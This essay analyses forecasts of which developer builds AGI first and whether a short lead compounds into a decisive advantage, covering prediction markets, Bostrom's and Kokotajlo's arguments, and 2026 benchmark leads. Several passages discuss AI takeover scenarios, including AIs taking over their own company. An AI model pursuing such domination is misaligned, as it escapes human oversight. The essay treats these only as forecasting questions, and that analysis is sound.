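In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain leads throughout, so someone certain of that story would give OpenBrain a 100 per cent chance of building AGI first. But the story has about seven developers, and the lead could be as short as three months.

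An effective number of four implies that forecasters don't expect any lead they can already see to last until AGI. If one company were clearly two years ahead today and they expected it to keep that lead, they would give it most of the probability. Their forecasts are compatible with a close race, and also with a company like Galvanic finding a new training method and leaving the others behind.

A platform could distinguish the two cases by asking how many months will pass between the first and second developers reaching AGI. The answer would be one or two in the close race and about 24 in the other case. The platform could also get a count of developers directly by asking how many will have AGI six months after the first one does.

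Both questions would be harder to resolve than the question of who is first. The companies might reach AGI internally and reveal it much later. A merger or an AI takeover like Sable's could remove the second developer, so the question would need a "never" option. Whoever resolved it would also have to judge two or more systems by the same definition of AGI, probably while their developers disputed the result.

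### One superintelligence or several

The closest existing market is Manifold's *There will be only one superintelligence*. Traders gave a 64 per cent chance that the first superintelligence would become a "singleton", which here means that it is more powerful than any single government.

Jacy Anthis, whose prediction the market is based on, explained that the answer is Yes if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any government before someone creates a second one. The first superintelligence's lead therefore has to be longer than the time it takes to gain power. A one-month lead is enough if gaining power takes a week, but a two-year lead is too short if it takes three years. When another trader asked whether the market was about a single winner or a "one horse race", Anthis replied that only the order of events mattered.

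The 64 per cent figure itself is weak evidence. It comes from 18 traders using play money, the market closes in 2300, and its creator decides the answer.

A Metaculus question with more forecasters covers the time between the first "weak" AGI and the first superintelligence. In October 2026, its 357 forecasters expected a gap of about 28 months, with a range from 8 months to nearly 10 years. If a follower stayed six months behind the leader, it would reach weak AGI about 22 months before the leader reached superintelligence, or only two months before at the low end of the range.

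### Governments, universities and dominant companies

Several Metaculus questions cover the kind of organisation that builds AGI first or what happens to the companies afterwards:

| Event | Forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AGI comes from a for-profit company | 87% | 129 | October 2026 |
| First AGI comes from a government project | 11% | 97 | October 2026 |
| First AGI comes from a nationalised organisation | 12% | 69 | December 2024 |
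| First AGI comes from a university | 4% | 92 | October 2024 |
| One AI company dominates the world economy five years after AGI | 5% | 78 | June 2026 |
| An AI company is a military power five years after AGI | 5% | 65 | June 2026 |

Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* gives nationalisation a low probability. This is relevant to mergers because governments that nationalised the labs would probably combine them. The low figure for universities fits the high cost of frontier training, but the 87 per cent for companies is consistent with either one leading company or ten.

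Metaculus forecasts for different types of developer can add up to more than 100 per cent. When the forecast for a university, on a question by the user MaxR, stood at 4 per cent, the forecasts on the parallel questions were 89 per cent for a for-profit corporation, 10 per cent for a non-profit and 10 per cent for a government project, a total of 113 per cent. Some overlap is legitimate, because a company can belong to a non-profit or work on a government project. But different people also answer each question, and nothing forces their answers to be consistent. *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (Metaculus, 2023) lists the types side by side, but its forecasts still added up to 106 per cent in July 2025, with 76 per cent for a for-profit and 15 per cent for a government.

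The median forecast on Metaculus is that a "Manhattan/Apollo project" for AGI will start in February 2028, within the period in which Aschenbrenner expects his government project. That is almost three years before the median date for AGI itself, November 2030, yet forecasters give a government project only an 11 per cent chance of reaching AGI first. They might expect the project to pay companies to do the work, as the Apollo programme did, or expect private companies to beat it. The forecasts also come from two groups, which may simply disagree.

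In November 2025, the page for *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024) showed a 20 per cent forecast that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029. That company or project might not be the first to build AGI.

Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024) is the site's most direct question about concentration, and its forecast has stayed between 3 and 7 per cent. A few forecasters have given much higher probabilities than the rest, so in October 2024 the median was 7 per cent but the mean was 14.

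The 5 per cent forecast for dominance is only weak evidence that forecasters expect a close race, though it seems to contradict the stories in which one company or its AI ends up in charge. A company could be two years ahead when AGI arrives and still not dominate the economy five years later, because a government broke it up, regulated it or took it over. Forecasters may also have a more modest idea of AGI than the scenario writers do. On Metaculus, they expect the world economy to be growing by about 7 per cent a year five years after AGI, and they give human extinction by then a 1 per cent chance. If AGI changes that little, even a long lead might not bring much power.

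### Manifold's rules for mergers and ties

A question about who will build AGI first needs a rule for ties and joint projects, and the choice of rule can decide the winner. Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, which has unusually detailed rules, defines AGI as AI that can do almost all human cognitive tasks at least as well as a median professional. The AI doesn't have to do physical work. As a test, it should match professionals in at least 95 per cent of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, up to the median salary for each job.

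The winner is the first developer to show its AGI in public, so a company that built AGI earlier but kept it secret would lose. If companies merge or collaborate, the one that leads the research wins. For example, if Meta bought Anthropic but Anthropic still led the research, Anthropic would win. If nobody clearly leads, the partner higher on the list wins.

OpenAI is at the top of the list, so the question would resolve to OpenAI if it developed AGI with Google DeepMind as an equal partner. A project led by a government would count as the government's, but a company's own work with government money would not. If American labs merged, the question could therefore resolve to OpenAI or to the government, depending on who ran the research.

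If nobody has built AGI by 2030, the market resolves to whoever has made the most progress. This rule may well decide the outcome because, according to The Information, traders on Manifold think AGI is as likely to arrive after 2036 as before. The price therefore partly reflects who traders expect to look strongest at the end of 2029, rather than who they expect to build AGI first.

In November 2025, traders on a Manifold market gave OpenAI and Microsoft together a 29 per cent chance of building AGI first, Google 24 per cent, Anthropic 12, Elon Musk's xAI 10, and a government or group of governments 9. The effective number of contenders was a little over five. In the same month, Alphabet was the favourite on Metaculus, with OpenAI well behind. The Information mentions two other Manifold markets that also favoured Google DeepMind.

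In Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, by contrast, if two listed companies merge, both win in proportion to their weight. The market's creator decides who leads by judging only the models the public can use, so anything companies keep in-house doesn't count.

### Markets on a single company

Many AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, concern either one company or any company. Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that these markets put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in the following year at 11 to 15 per cent. An announcement depends on OpenAI's progress and its willingness to make the claim. A company might announce AGI to impress investors, or avoid the term to keep from alarming regulators.

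Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* describes a Kalshi contract that works the same way. It pays out if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI, but not if a company only calls a system "AGI-level" or "near-AGI". In June 2026 traders gave such an announcement a 64 per cent chance before 2029. The payout would be the same whether one company was years ahead or six announced AGI in the same week.

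Adding up contracts on separate companies doesn't help much in estimating how many will build AGI. In May 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* gave Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI a 14 per cent chance each of announcing AGI before 2027, and Google DeepMind 12 per cent. More than one company could make the announcement, so the chance that at least one would isn't necessarily the sum of these figures. It would be about 14 per cent if the companies all announced together or not at all, and 54 per cent if no two of them could both announce. The prices are consistent with either case, but in the first, four companies would have AGI within months of each other, at least by their own account, and in the second only one would.

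Traders put far more money into a question about released models. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reported that by 14 August 2026 they had traded over $8.7 million on Kalshi on which company would have the best AI at the end of the year. Anthropic's odds were 66.2 per cent, OpenAI's 14.5 and xAI's 9.4. Kalshi settles the market using LM Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes for the better of two anonymous answers.

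The effective number in that market was about 2.1, half the Metaculus figure from two months earlier. The market's subject is narrower, but much of the difference is probably due to the time horizon. Traders had to look four and a half months ahead, while Metaculus forecasters have to look several years ahead. Today's leader can fall behind over several years, so the probability spreads out even if the field stays the same. A lead of a single point is enough to win, so Anthropic's 66 per cent doesn't measure the size of its lead.

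### Few forecasters and distant dates

The question on who will develop AGI first had 98 forecasters in October 2026, while the question on when AGI will arrive had about 1,900. RyanBeck's (2024) question on whether a lab would claim AGI in 2025 had 371. Questions about the structure of the field attract even fewer people. In June 2026, Metaculus had 41 forecasters on how many new labs would become leading labs within two years of being founded, and three on whether particular AI companies would be nationalised before 2030. With so few forecasters, a handful of newcomers can change a forecast without any new information.

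Old forecasts are another problem. In late October 2026, the forecast range for the start of a Manhattan-style project still began in July. Either some forecasters thought the project had already started, or many hadn't updated their forecasts.

Forecasts are also less accurate for more distant events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters, the people with the best records, predicted events 300 days away about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. AGI in November 2030 would be nearly 1,500 days from October 2026, so the study is little guide to accuracy at that distance.

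The expected date moves a lot too. The median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from February 2033 in June 2026 to November 2030 in October. An earlier date gives a new company less time to catch up, so a forecast of who will be first should change whenever the expected date does.

Distant dates may also distort market prices. In the Kalshi contract, the chance of an AGI announcement is 64 per cent before 2029, 71 per cent by the start of 2030 and 73 per cent by the start of 2031. If nobody had announced AGI by the start of 2030, the last two prices would imply only a 7 per cent chance of an announcement during that year, which is hard to reconcile with the 64 per cent chance before 2029. Perhaps traders expect an announcement either soon or not for a long time, or perhaps few want to tie up money for years to correct the later prices.

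### Who is on the list

Whoever writes a question with fixed options has to guess which developers will matter. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* listed six well-known AI companies and "Another organization". Forecasters made OpenAI the narrow favourite at 29 per cent, and gave 28 per cent to "Another organization", which was the correct answer. Because that option covered every outsider, the forecast couldn't show which outsiders were strongest. The example is limited evidence about AGI forecasts, because it had only 23 forecasters and an outsider can win a prize contest much more easily than a race to build AGI.

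Manifold's market on human-level AGI has no Chinese option, so its prices don't show how likely a Chinese developer is to be first. A win for DeepSeek would count as "Another specific company", as would a win for any American start-up, and a state collective like the one in *AI 2027* might count as a government. The market on who would lead at the end of 2025, however, lists "A Chinese company", at 3 per cent.

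### Asking about leads directly

A researcher who wants to forecast how long the second developer will take to build AGI after the first could hire a team of superforecasters or ask AI forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions and will answer almost anything. But the AI forecasters' record comes mostly from questions that resolve within months, and many of these forecasters are built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies they would be making forecasts about.

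The most useful questions for checking a scenario would be conditional, such as how likely the leading developer is to pause if only three frontier developers remain in 2028. Prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because they have to refund everyone if the condition isn't met. About a year before the article, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and AI systems forecast, found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

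Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a scenario writer who reads it as the effect of having fewer developers. For example, there might be only three developers in 2028 because governments closed the others in response to a serious accident. A pause would then be more likely, but because of the accident, not the number of developers.

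## Whether a small lead grows or shrinks once AI does AI research

Many scenario writers think a two-week lead in developing AGI would matter about as much as a two-year lead, because they expect even a short lead to become overwhelming once AI systems do the research. If they are right, a close race among six companies can still produce a single winner. Most scenarios with a single leader rely mainly on this assumption.

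### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough for a project to achieve "complete world domination". A project could have this advantage and never use it.

Whether the leading project gets far ahead depends partly on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. If it lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before any other began. If it lasts many years, several projects could go through it at the same time without any of them getting far ahead. Takeoffs of months or a few years could go either way.

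To judge how far apart competing AI projects might be, Bostrom looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The loser trailed by about 49 months on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. These gaps are all longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Mathematical ideas may be a closer parallel to AI, because nobody has to build a factory to use them. British government cryptographers knew two of the main methods of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, before academics published them in 1976 and 1978.

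Several projects can be in a takeoff at once and still finish far apart. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first one reaches the top and starts down the other side. Suppose the leader begins a year-long takeoff six months before its rival. Each project's AI needs nine months to reach the crossover, the point after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. The leader's AI then becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

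He also sketches a growth curve as an illustration. Before the crossover, an AI's capability doubles every 18 months. Afterwards the AI's own work adds to that of the people improving it, so the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the AI becomes a thousand times more capable within a year and a half. Suppose a rival follows the same curve six months later. The leader stays six months ahead, but the ratio between their capabilities grows. The leader is 1.3 times as capable as the rival at the leader's crossover, 2.3 times a year after it, 8 times 17 months after it, and about 260 times by the time the leader has improved a thousandfold.

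### Why a constant lead can mean a growing gap

The same thing happens with any curve that gets steeper. Progress in algorithms can be counted in ordinary months, meaning the progress a developer would make in a month without AI assistance. A developer with an AI R&D progress multiplier of 10 makes ten ordinary months of progress in each calendar month.

Now suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does, T months later. It will always need T months to reach the leader's present capability, so the lead stays at T. What separates the two at any moment is the progress the leader made in the last T months:

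capability gap = T × the leader's average multiplier over the last T months

If the multiplier is constant, the gaps in ordinary months are:

| Multiplier | Lead of half a month | Lead of 2 months | Lead of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 50 | 150 |
| 50 | 25 | 100 | 300 |

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a two-month lead over DeepCent in August 2027, and its algorithmic progress is 25 times faster than the ordinary rate. At that speed, the lead equals about 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, or four years. This is somewhat too high, because OpenBrain's multiplier was only 10 in June. If it rose evenly over the two months, it averaged 17.5, and the gap is 35 months. The gap in overall progress is also smaller than the gap in algorithms. If algorithms account for half of ordinary progress and hardware keeps growing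 at its usual rate, a multiplier of 25 makes overall progress 13 times faster, so a two-month lead equals 26 months of ordinary progress.

DeepCent's own multiplier in August is 10. At that speed, it would need at least three and a half months to make up 35 ordinary months of progress. It can stay two months behind only if its research accelerates as OpenBrain's did. In the race ending, it is three months behind by November.

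### Kokotajlo's correction

Kokotajlo himself once confused the lead with the gap. In 2019 he argued that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a soft takeoff, which he described as something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year technological lead was probably enough to dominate everyone else during the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough in a soft takeoff, and he considered leads of that length fairly common. He expected the leader to keep or extend its lead because it could hoard its discoveries, attract the best staff and lobby for rules that keep newcomers out.

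Readers objected that a company that hoards its technology gives up revenue that its rivals can spend on more research, and that in a fast-growing economy even rich investors may soon be unable to keep up. One reply was that a company can sell access to a product without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo also pointed out that a government could tax the booming economy to fund a secret project, which is one reason a state might keep a lead that a company would lose.

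Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because of a mistake that none of the critics had found. He had measured leads sometimes in secret ideas and sometimes in calendar time. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays fixed. He compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart, where the distance between them grows but the time between them doesn't.

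If the projects get most of their ideas from public research, the lead in time shrinks as that research speeds up. Suppose a follower is 36 ideas behind. If everyone gains one idea a month, the follower needs three years to reach the leader's current total. At ten ideas a month, it needs less than four months. Kokotajlo thinks that when the leader makes only a small part of the general progress itself, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the 20th century.

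The leader's share of all progress is therefore crucial. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. The leader's share also matters to an older objection to Bostrom, that a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could hardly improve software faster than everyone else combined. The objection was that good software has thousands of parts, and better tools also help people outside the project. It was stronger in 2014, when AI projects were small. OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute and is working on general models rather than thousands of separate programs.

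### When the lead itself grows

A follower seldom repeats the leader's path at exactly the same speed. If it works at a fraction s of the leader's speed from the same starting point, each stretch takes it 1/s times as long. After the leader has worked for t months, an initial lead of T months has become

T + t × (1/s − 1)

If a follower starts three months behind the leader and works 80 per cent as fast, it needs 15 months to do what the leader did in 12, so after a year it is six months behind. At half the leader's speed, it is 15 months behind. If it works 25 per cent faster than the leader did, perhaps because it knows which approaches work, it is about two and a half weeks behind.

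The most obvious reason for a follower to be slower is having less compute for experiments, training runs and AI agents. But a developer with half as many chips won't necessarily make only half as much progress.

A follower's AI may also be less helpful for AI research than the leader's was at the same stage. OpenBrain deliberately trains Agent-1 to help with research, and its own large codebase is useful training data. Another company might have an equally capable model overall but have trained it mainly for office work or conversation, so its research would speed up less. This difference would probably be temporary because the company could change its priorities once it saw what OpenBrain was doing, but it would lose time first.

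These disadvantages can compound. A follower that is slower in 2027 has worse AI assistants in 2028 than the leader does, while the leader's income from its better models pays for more chips. This could turn a nearly level field into one with a single leading developer. But it requires a real difference in speed, which a lead in time alone doesn't produce. Two companies that started three months apart with the same chips, methods and access to ideas would stay three months apart, however fast they progressed.

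### Diminishing returns

The gap grows only while research accelerates. Suppose the leader doubles its AI's capability in six months and a follower repeats the path six months behind. If discoveries remain easy enough to find, each doubling might take 20 per cent less time than the one before. If they become too hard, each might take 25 per cent more time:

| Doublings the leader has completed | Leader's capability relative to the follower's if doublings get 20% shorter | The same if doublings get 25% longer |
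|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 5 | 4.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 26 times | 1.1 times |

The follower is six months behind in every cell of the table, even where longer doublings let it nearly catch up in capability. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite for returns to research effort imply the shorter doublings, but the evidence is preliminary.

A slower follower can also fall further behind in time without falling further behind in capability, so it could still sell almost the same product as the leader. Suppose each new step requires as much research as all the previous steps combined, and the follower does half as much research each month as the leader. The follower is always one step behind, but each step takes longer than the last. When the leader has worked for 8 months, the follower needs 8 more months to reach the leader's current level. When the leader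 has worked for 16 months, the follower needs 16 more.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord examines singular growth, in which capability would head towards infinity at a definite date, as in Bostrom's 18-month illustration. Ord argues that this is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the generation time, the time taken to go once around the feedback loop, must fall rapidly towards zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching such a date.

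The time it takes to build each generation of AI also affects how far followers fall behind. If training and testing a better AI researcher takes at least two months, a follower two months behind is one generation behind, and will stay one generation behind unless something else slows it down. That gap might be large if each generation improves a lot on the last, which could happen with a lot of compute and many good ideas. But if generations take two months each, the gap can't grow to hundreds of generations in an afternoon, as it could if an AI rewrote itself every few minutes.

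### Slipstream effects

Bostrom noted that a cyclist riding close behind another is sheltered from the wind, but loses this shelter by falling too far back. Similarly, an AI developer far enough behind the leader may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, because they only work on systems it doesn't have.

One critic of *AI 2027* thinks that knowledge will keep spreading from the leading developer to its rivals. The critic says OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others are close together, so it is a serious mistake to assume that one front-runner is at least three months ahead of its competitors. Researchers take their knowledge to new employers despite confidentiality agreements, talk at parties and publish results. OpenAI was once clearly ahead and lost its lead in these ways, according to the critic.

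A member of the *AI 2027* team replied that the tabletop exercises keep the companies separate, and acknowledged seeing the race as closer than six months earlier. The team member still thought the scenario was a reasonable guess, because regression to the mean should give some company a lead of a couple of months again within a few years. That may be right, but it supports only the size of the lead and gives no reason to expect the same company to hold it from 2025 until the end of the scenario.

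Gossip is not the only way followers can learn from the leader. A leaked training method could save a follower months of failed experiments. A thief who copies a model's weights can also use the model as a research assistant, and *AI 2027* estimates that stealing Agent-1 would have let China do research nearly 50 per cent faster. Followers can also imitate the leader without inside information, because a released product shows that something is possible and often hints at how to do it.

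Whether this keeps developers close together depends on how fast ideas spread once research speeds up. If ideas reach rivals after a month, a rival with similar resources need not fall more than about a month behind. But at a multiplier of 25, a month brings as much progress as 25 ordinary months. Staff may not change jobs more often than they do now, and a researcher who waits three months between employers would arrive with knowledge that is 75 ordinary months out of date. One commenter on Kokotajlo's correction similarly argued that leaks and spying depend on people and may not speed up as much as the technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but wasn't sure it would be enough to offset the shrinking of leads.

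Automation may also weaken the slipstream. When AI agents do most of the research, fewer people know the important ideas, and Bostrom points out that an AI has no disgruntled employees whom a competitor could hire. On the other hand, more of a company's knowledge would be in its models, and a thief could take all of it at once. The slipstream argument is therefore quite strong for the years before research is automated and weaker for the months afterwards, when the lead would have to grow for a single-leader scenario to happen.

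### How far ahead is far enough

A gap of 50 ordinary months in algorithms may or may not be decisive. Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead was the Gulf War, in which the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. At a multiplier of 25, a developer would need a lead of 10 to 14 months to be that far ahead in ordinary algorithmic progress, while OpenBrain's two-month lead would equal about four years. Four years of progress in algorithms might matter much more than four years of progress in military hardware, or it might matter less at first, since people would still have to build any weapon the AI designed.

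In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. A country that has the bomb and expects its rival to have one next year can strike now and win, or give up its advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike the Soviet Union in 1947, but the United States did not attack. By this account, a decisive advantage lasts only as long as the lead, so the leader loses it if using it takes longer than the follower needs to catch up.

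It is disputed whether the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace's (2014) online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant argued that it could have done so with its first few bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its industry to Germany. KatjaGrace thought American domination plausible, but noted that a small group would have had a hard time achieving it. That is a problem for scenarios in which a single company, with no army, does the same.

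In the same discussion, participants considered a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive. Christiano noted that even this team, with an output of $10 trillion, would produce only a modest fraction of world output. With a 1,000-fold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate the assets of an economically dominant firm than the firm was to take over the world by theft. Frontier developers now have far larger budgets. A company that had spent $100 billion, as OpenBrain had by late 2025, would need only a 100-fold increase to reach $10 trillion.

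Christiano's main exception was a very rapid change that surprised most of the world, after which a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might suddenly own what mattered most. He thought such a change unlikely, and without one he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. In his later exchange with Kokotajlo, quoted in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that he expected a company to take over the US government through lobbying and activism, using its technology, rather than go to war with it. He usually assumed that the company's AIs had already taken over the company.

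Another commenter on the correction suggested that the power to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in calendar time. Kokotajlo accepted that this might be a better model. It would partly restore his original conclusion, because the lead in ideas can grow while the lead in months stays fixed. But his argument still requires the leader to make much of its progress itself, and the gap to become decisive before a rival or a government intervenes.

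### Evidence up to 2026

If AI were already compounding a leader's advantage, the leader's research should be speeding up more than its rivals'. The available figures are mostly about code. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, the number of lines of code each of its engineers merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Anthropic's model Claude started to run code rather than only suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the merged code, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

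Anthropic's engineers typically merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. This does not imply that research sped up eightfold. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and an engineer who can produce code with little effort may write code that wasn't worth writing before.

Suppose, generously, that coding became eight times faster and the rest of the work didn't change. Research as a whole would go 1.3 times faster if coding had taken a quarter of the time, and 1.8 times faster if it had taken half. To reach the multiplier of 1.5 that *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain in early 2026, coding would have had to take 38 per cent of the time, and to reach 2, 57 per cent. If coding had taken half the time, even infinitely fast coding would only double the pace, because the other work,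 such as waiting for experiments, would take as long as before. If models also help to choose experiments and interpret results, the multiplier could be higher.

Anthropic has an interest in impressive figures about its own product, and Fortune (2026) notes that it published these while preparing to sell shares to the public. However, the report containing them also urged an industry-wide pause in AI development, which seems unlikely to attract investors. Anthropic also said that AI had not yet reached full recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its successor on its own, and that this isn't inevitable. Compounding could start well before that point, because a multiplier of 2 or 3 is enough to widen the gap between companies a few months apart.

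METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, published a note by two researchers who study how AI may accelerate AI research. They complain that people define "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways. Although capabilities have grown rapidly for five years, the researchers still treat it as an open question whether to expect an acceleration. Fast growth alone can't answer it, since developers have also been adding compute and staff.

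Anthropic's figures also include no comparison with its rivals. Outsiders can use its coding tool, Claude Code, and other developers have their own coding agents. If these tools speed up everyone's research by about the same factor, they would widen the capability gap for a given lead without making the lead longer. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company three months ahead would have a gap of four and a half months of progress at the ordinary pace, which a follower might still close with one good idea.

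## The leading developers of 2025 and 2026 compared with the assumptions

In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within a few months of each other, and the best Chinese models were roughly half a year behind. Few of the accounts described so far expected the leading developers to be this close. How close they appear depends on whether one compares their models' scores, the number of months the others need to match the best model, or each developer's share of the world's computing power.

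### Who scores highest

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first version of GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 has had the longest stay since then, a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the summer of 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

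The lead on the index has changed again since. In September GPT-6 Astra took first place with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By late October it shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 against GPT-6 Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*). Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, places Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index.

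How long a model stays at the top also measures its developer's lead if a rival's model replaces it, because that is how long the rival took to catch up. The median of seven weeks is well below the lead of 3 to 9 months in *AI 2027*, and o1's three months only just reach the bottom of that range.

Some models lost first place to another model from the same company, though, so the company led for longer than the model did. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, the record passed from o1-mini to o1, then to Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. Only two of those four changes moved the lead to another company, and OpenAI held it from September 2024 until the end of March 2025.

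Other changes in the lead were too small to mean much. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, Google took the lead in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 points), and OpenAI took it back 23 days later with GPT-5.2 (153.7). Epoch's range of likely scores for both models is about 151 to 161, so either could have been the better one. Epoch also raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 166 in September to 169 in November, a revision larger than the gap that had separated it from Fable 5.1. Since November Epoch has published the chance that one model is more capable than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, so that lead is not clear.

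The leader also depends on the task. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the record in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and AI research, but calls it bad at software engineering. Scenarios in which a company pulls ahead by automating its own research need a leader in coding and research, which may have been a different company from the overall leader then.

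Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks the same three companies at the top, but the gaps between them change quickly. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Opus 5.5 a score of 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. Three weeks later, Fable 5.2 had 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Someone counting frontier developers in October might have left Google out and then had to add it back within three weeks.

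### How many months apart the American companies are

The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of one point is worth a little under a month. The scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 give these rough distances:

| Developer | Model | Score | Behind GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2 months |
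| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4 months |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 8 months |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 8 months |

The uncertainty in a single score is about as large as the range of scores in the table, but the order of the groups is plausible, with three American companies close together, Meta slightly behind and the Chinese companies further back.

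Release dates give similar results. OpenAI took 23 days to match Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic took 11 weeks, until it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra corresponds to about four months, which is the size of lead *AI 2027* assumes. The lead stayed that large for at most eight days, because Artificial Analysis rated GPT-6.2 Astra five points higher than its predecessor.

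The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also estimated the gap in early 2026, when it compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that the race was closer than predicted, with "more like a 0-2 month lead between the top US AGI companies". Every lead in the scenario is longer than two months.

The grading doesn't explain how the estimate was reached or name the leader. One reader objected that the grade is hard to check without knowing which company is supposed to be ahead, and doubted that any company was still in the lead, since the companies had focused on different things and were ahead in different areas. Those complaints are fair, but the ECI figures support the estimate.

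The rest of the AI Futures Project's grading is more favourable to the scenario. It found that measurable progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence that *AI 2027* puts in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. To lead throughout, as it does in the scenario, OpenBrain would have to stay ahead for about one and a half times as long, starting from a smaller lead.

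The AI Futures Project also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. That may be part of the reason no company took a clear lead in 2025, since rivals can't quickly match a model much larger than they can afford to train.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

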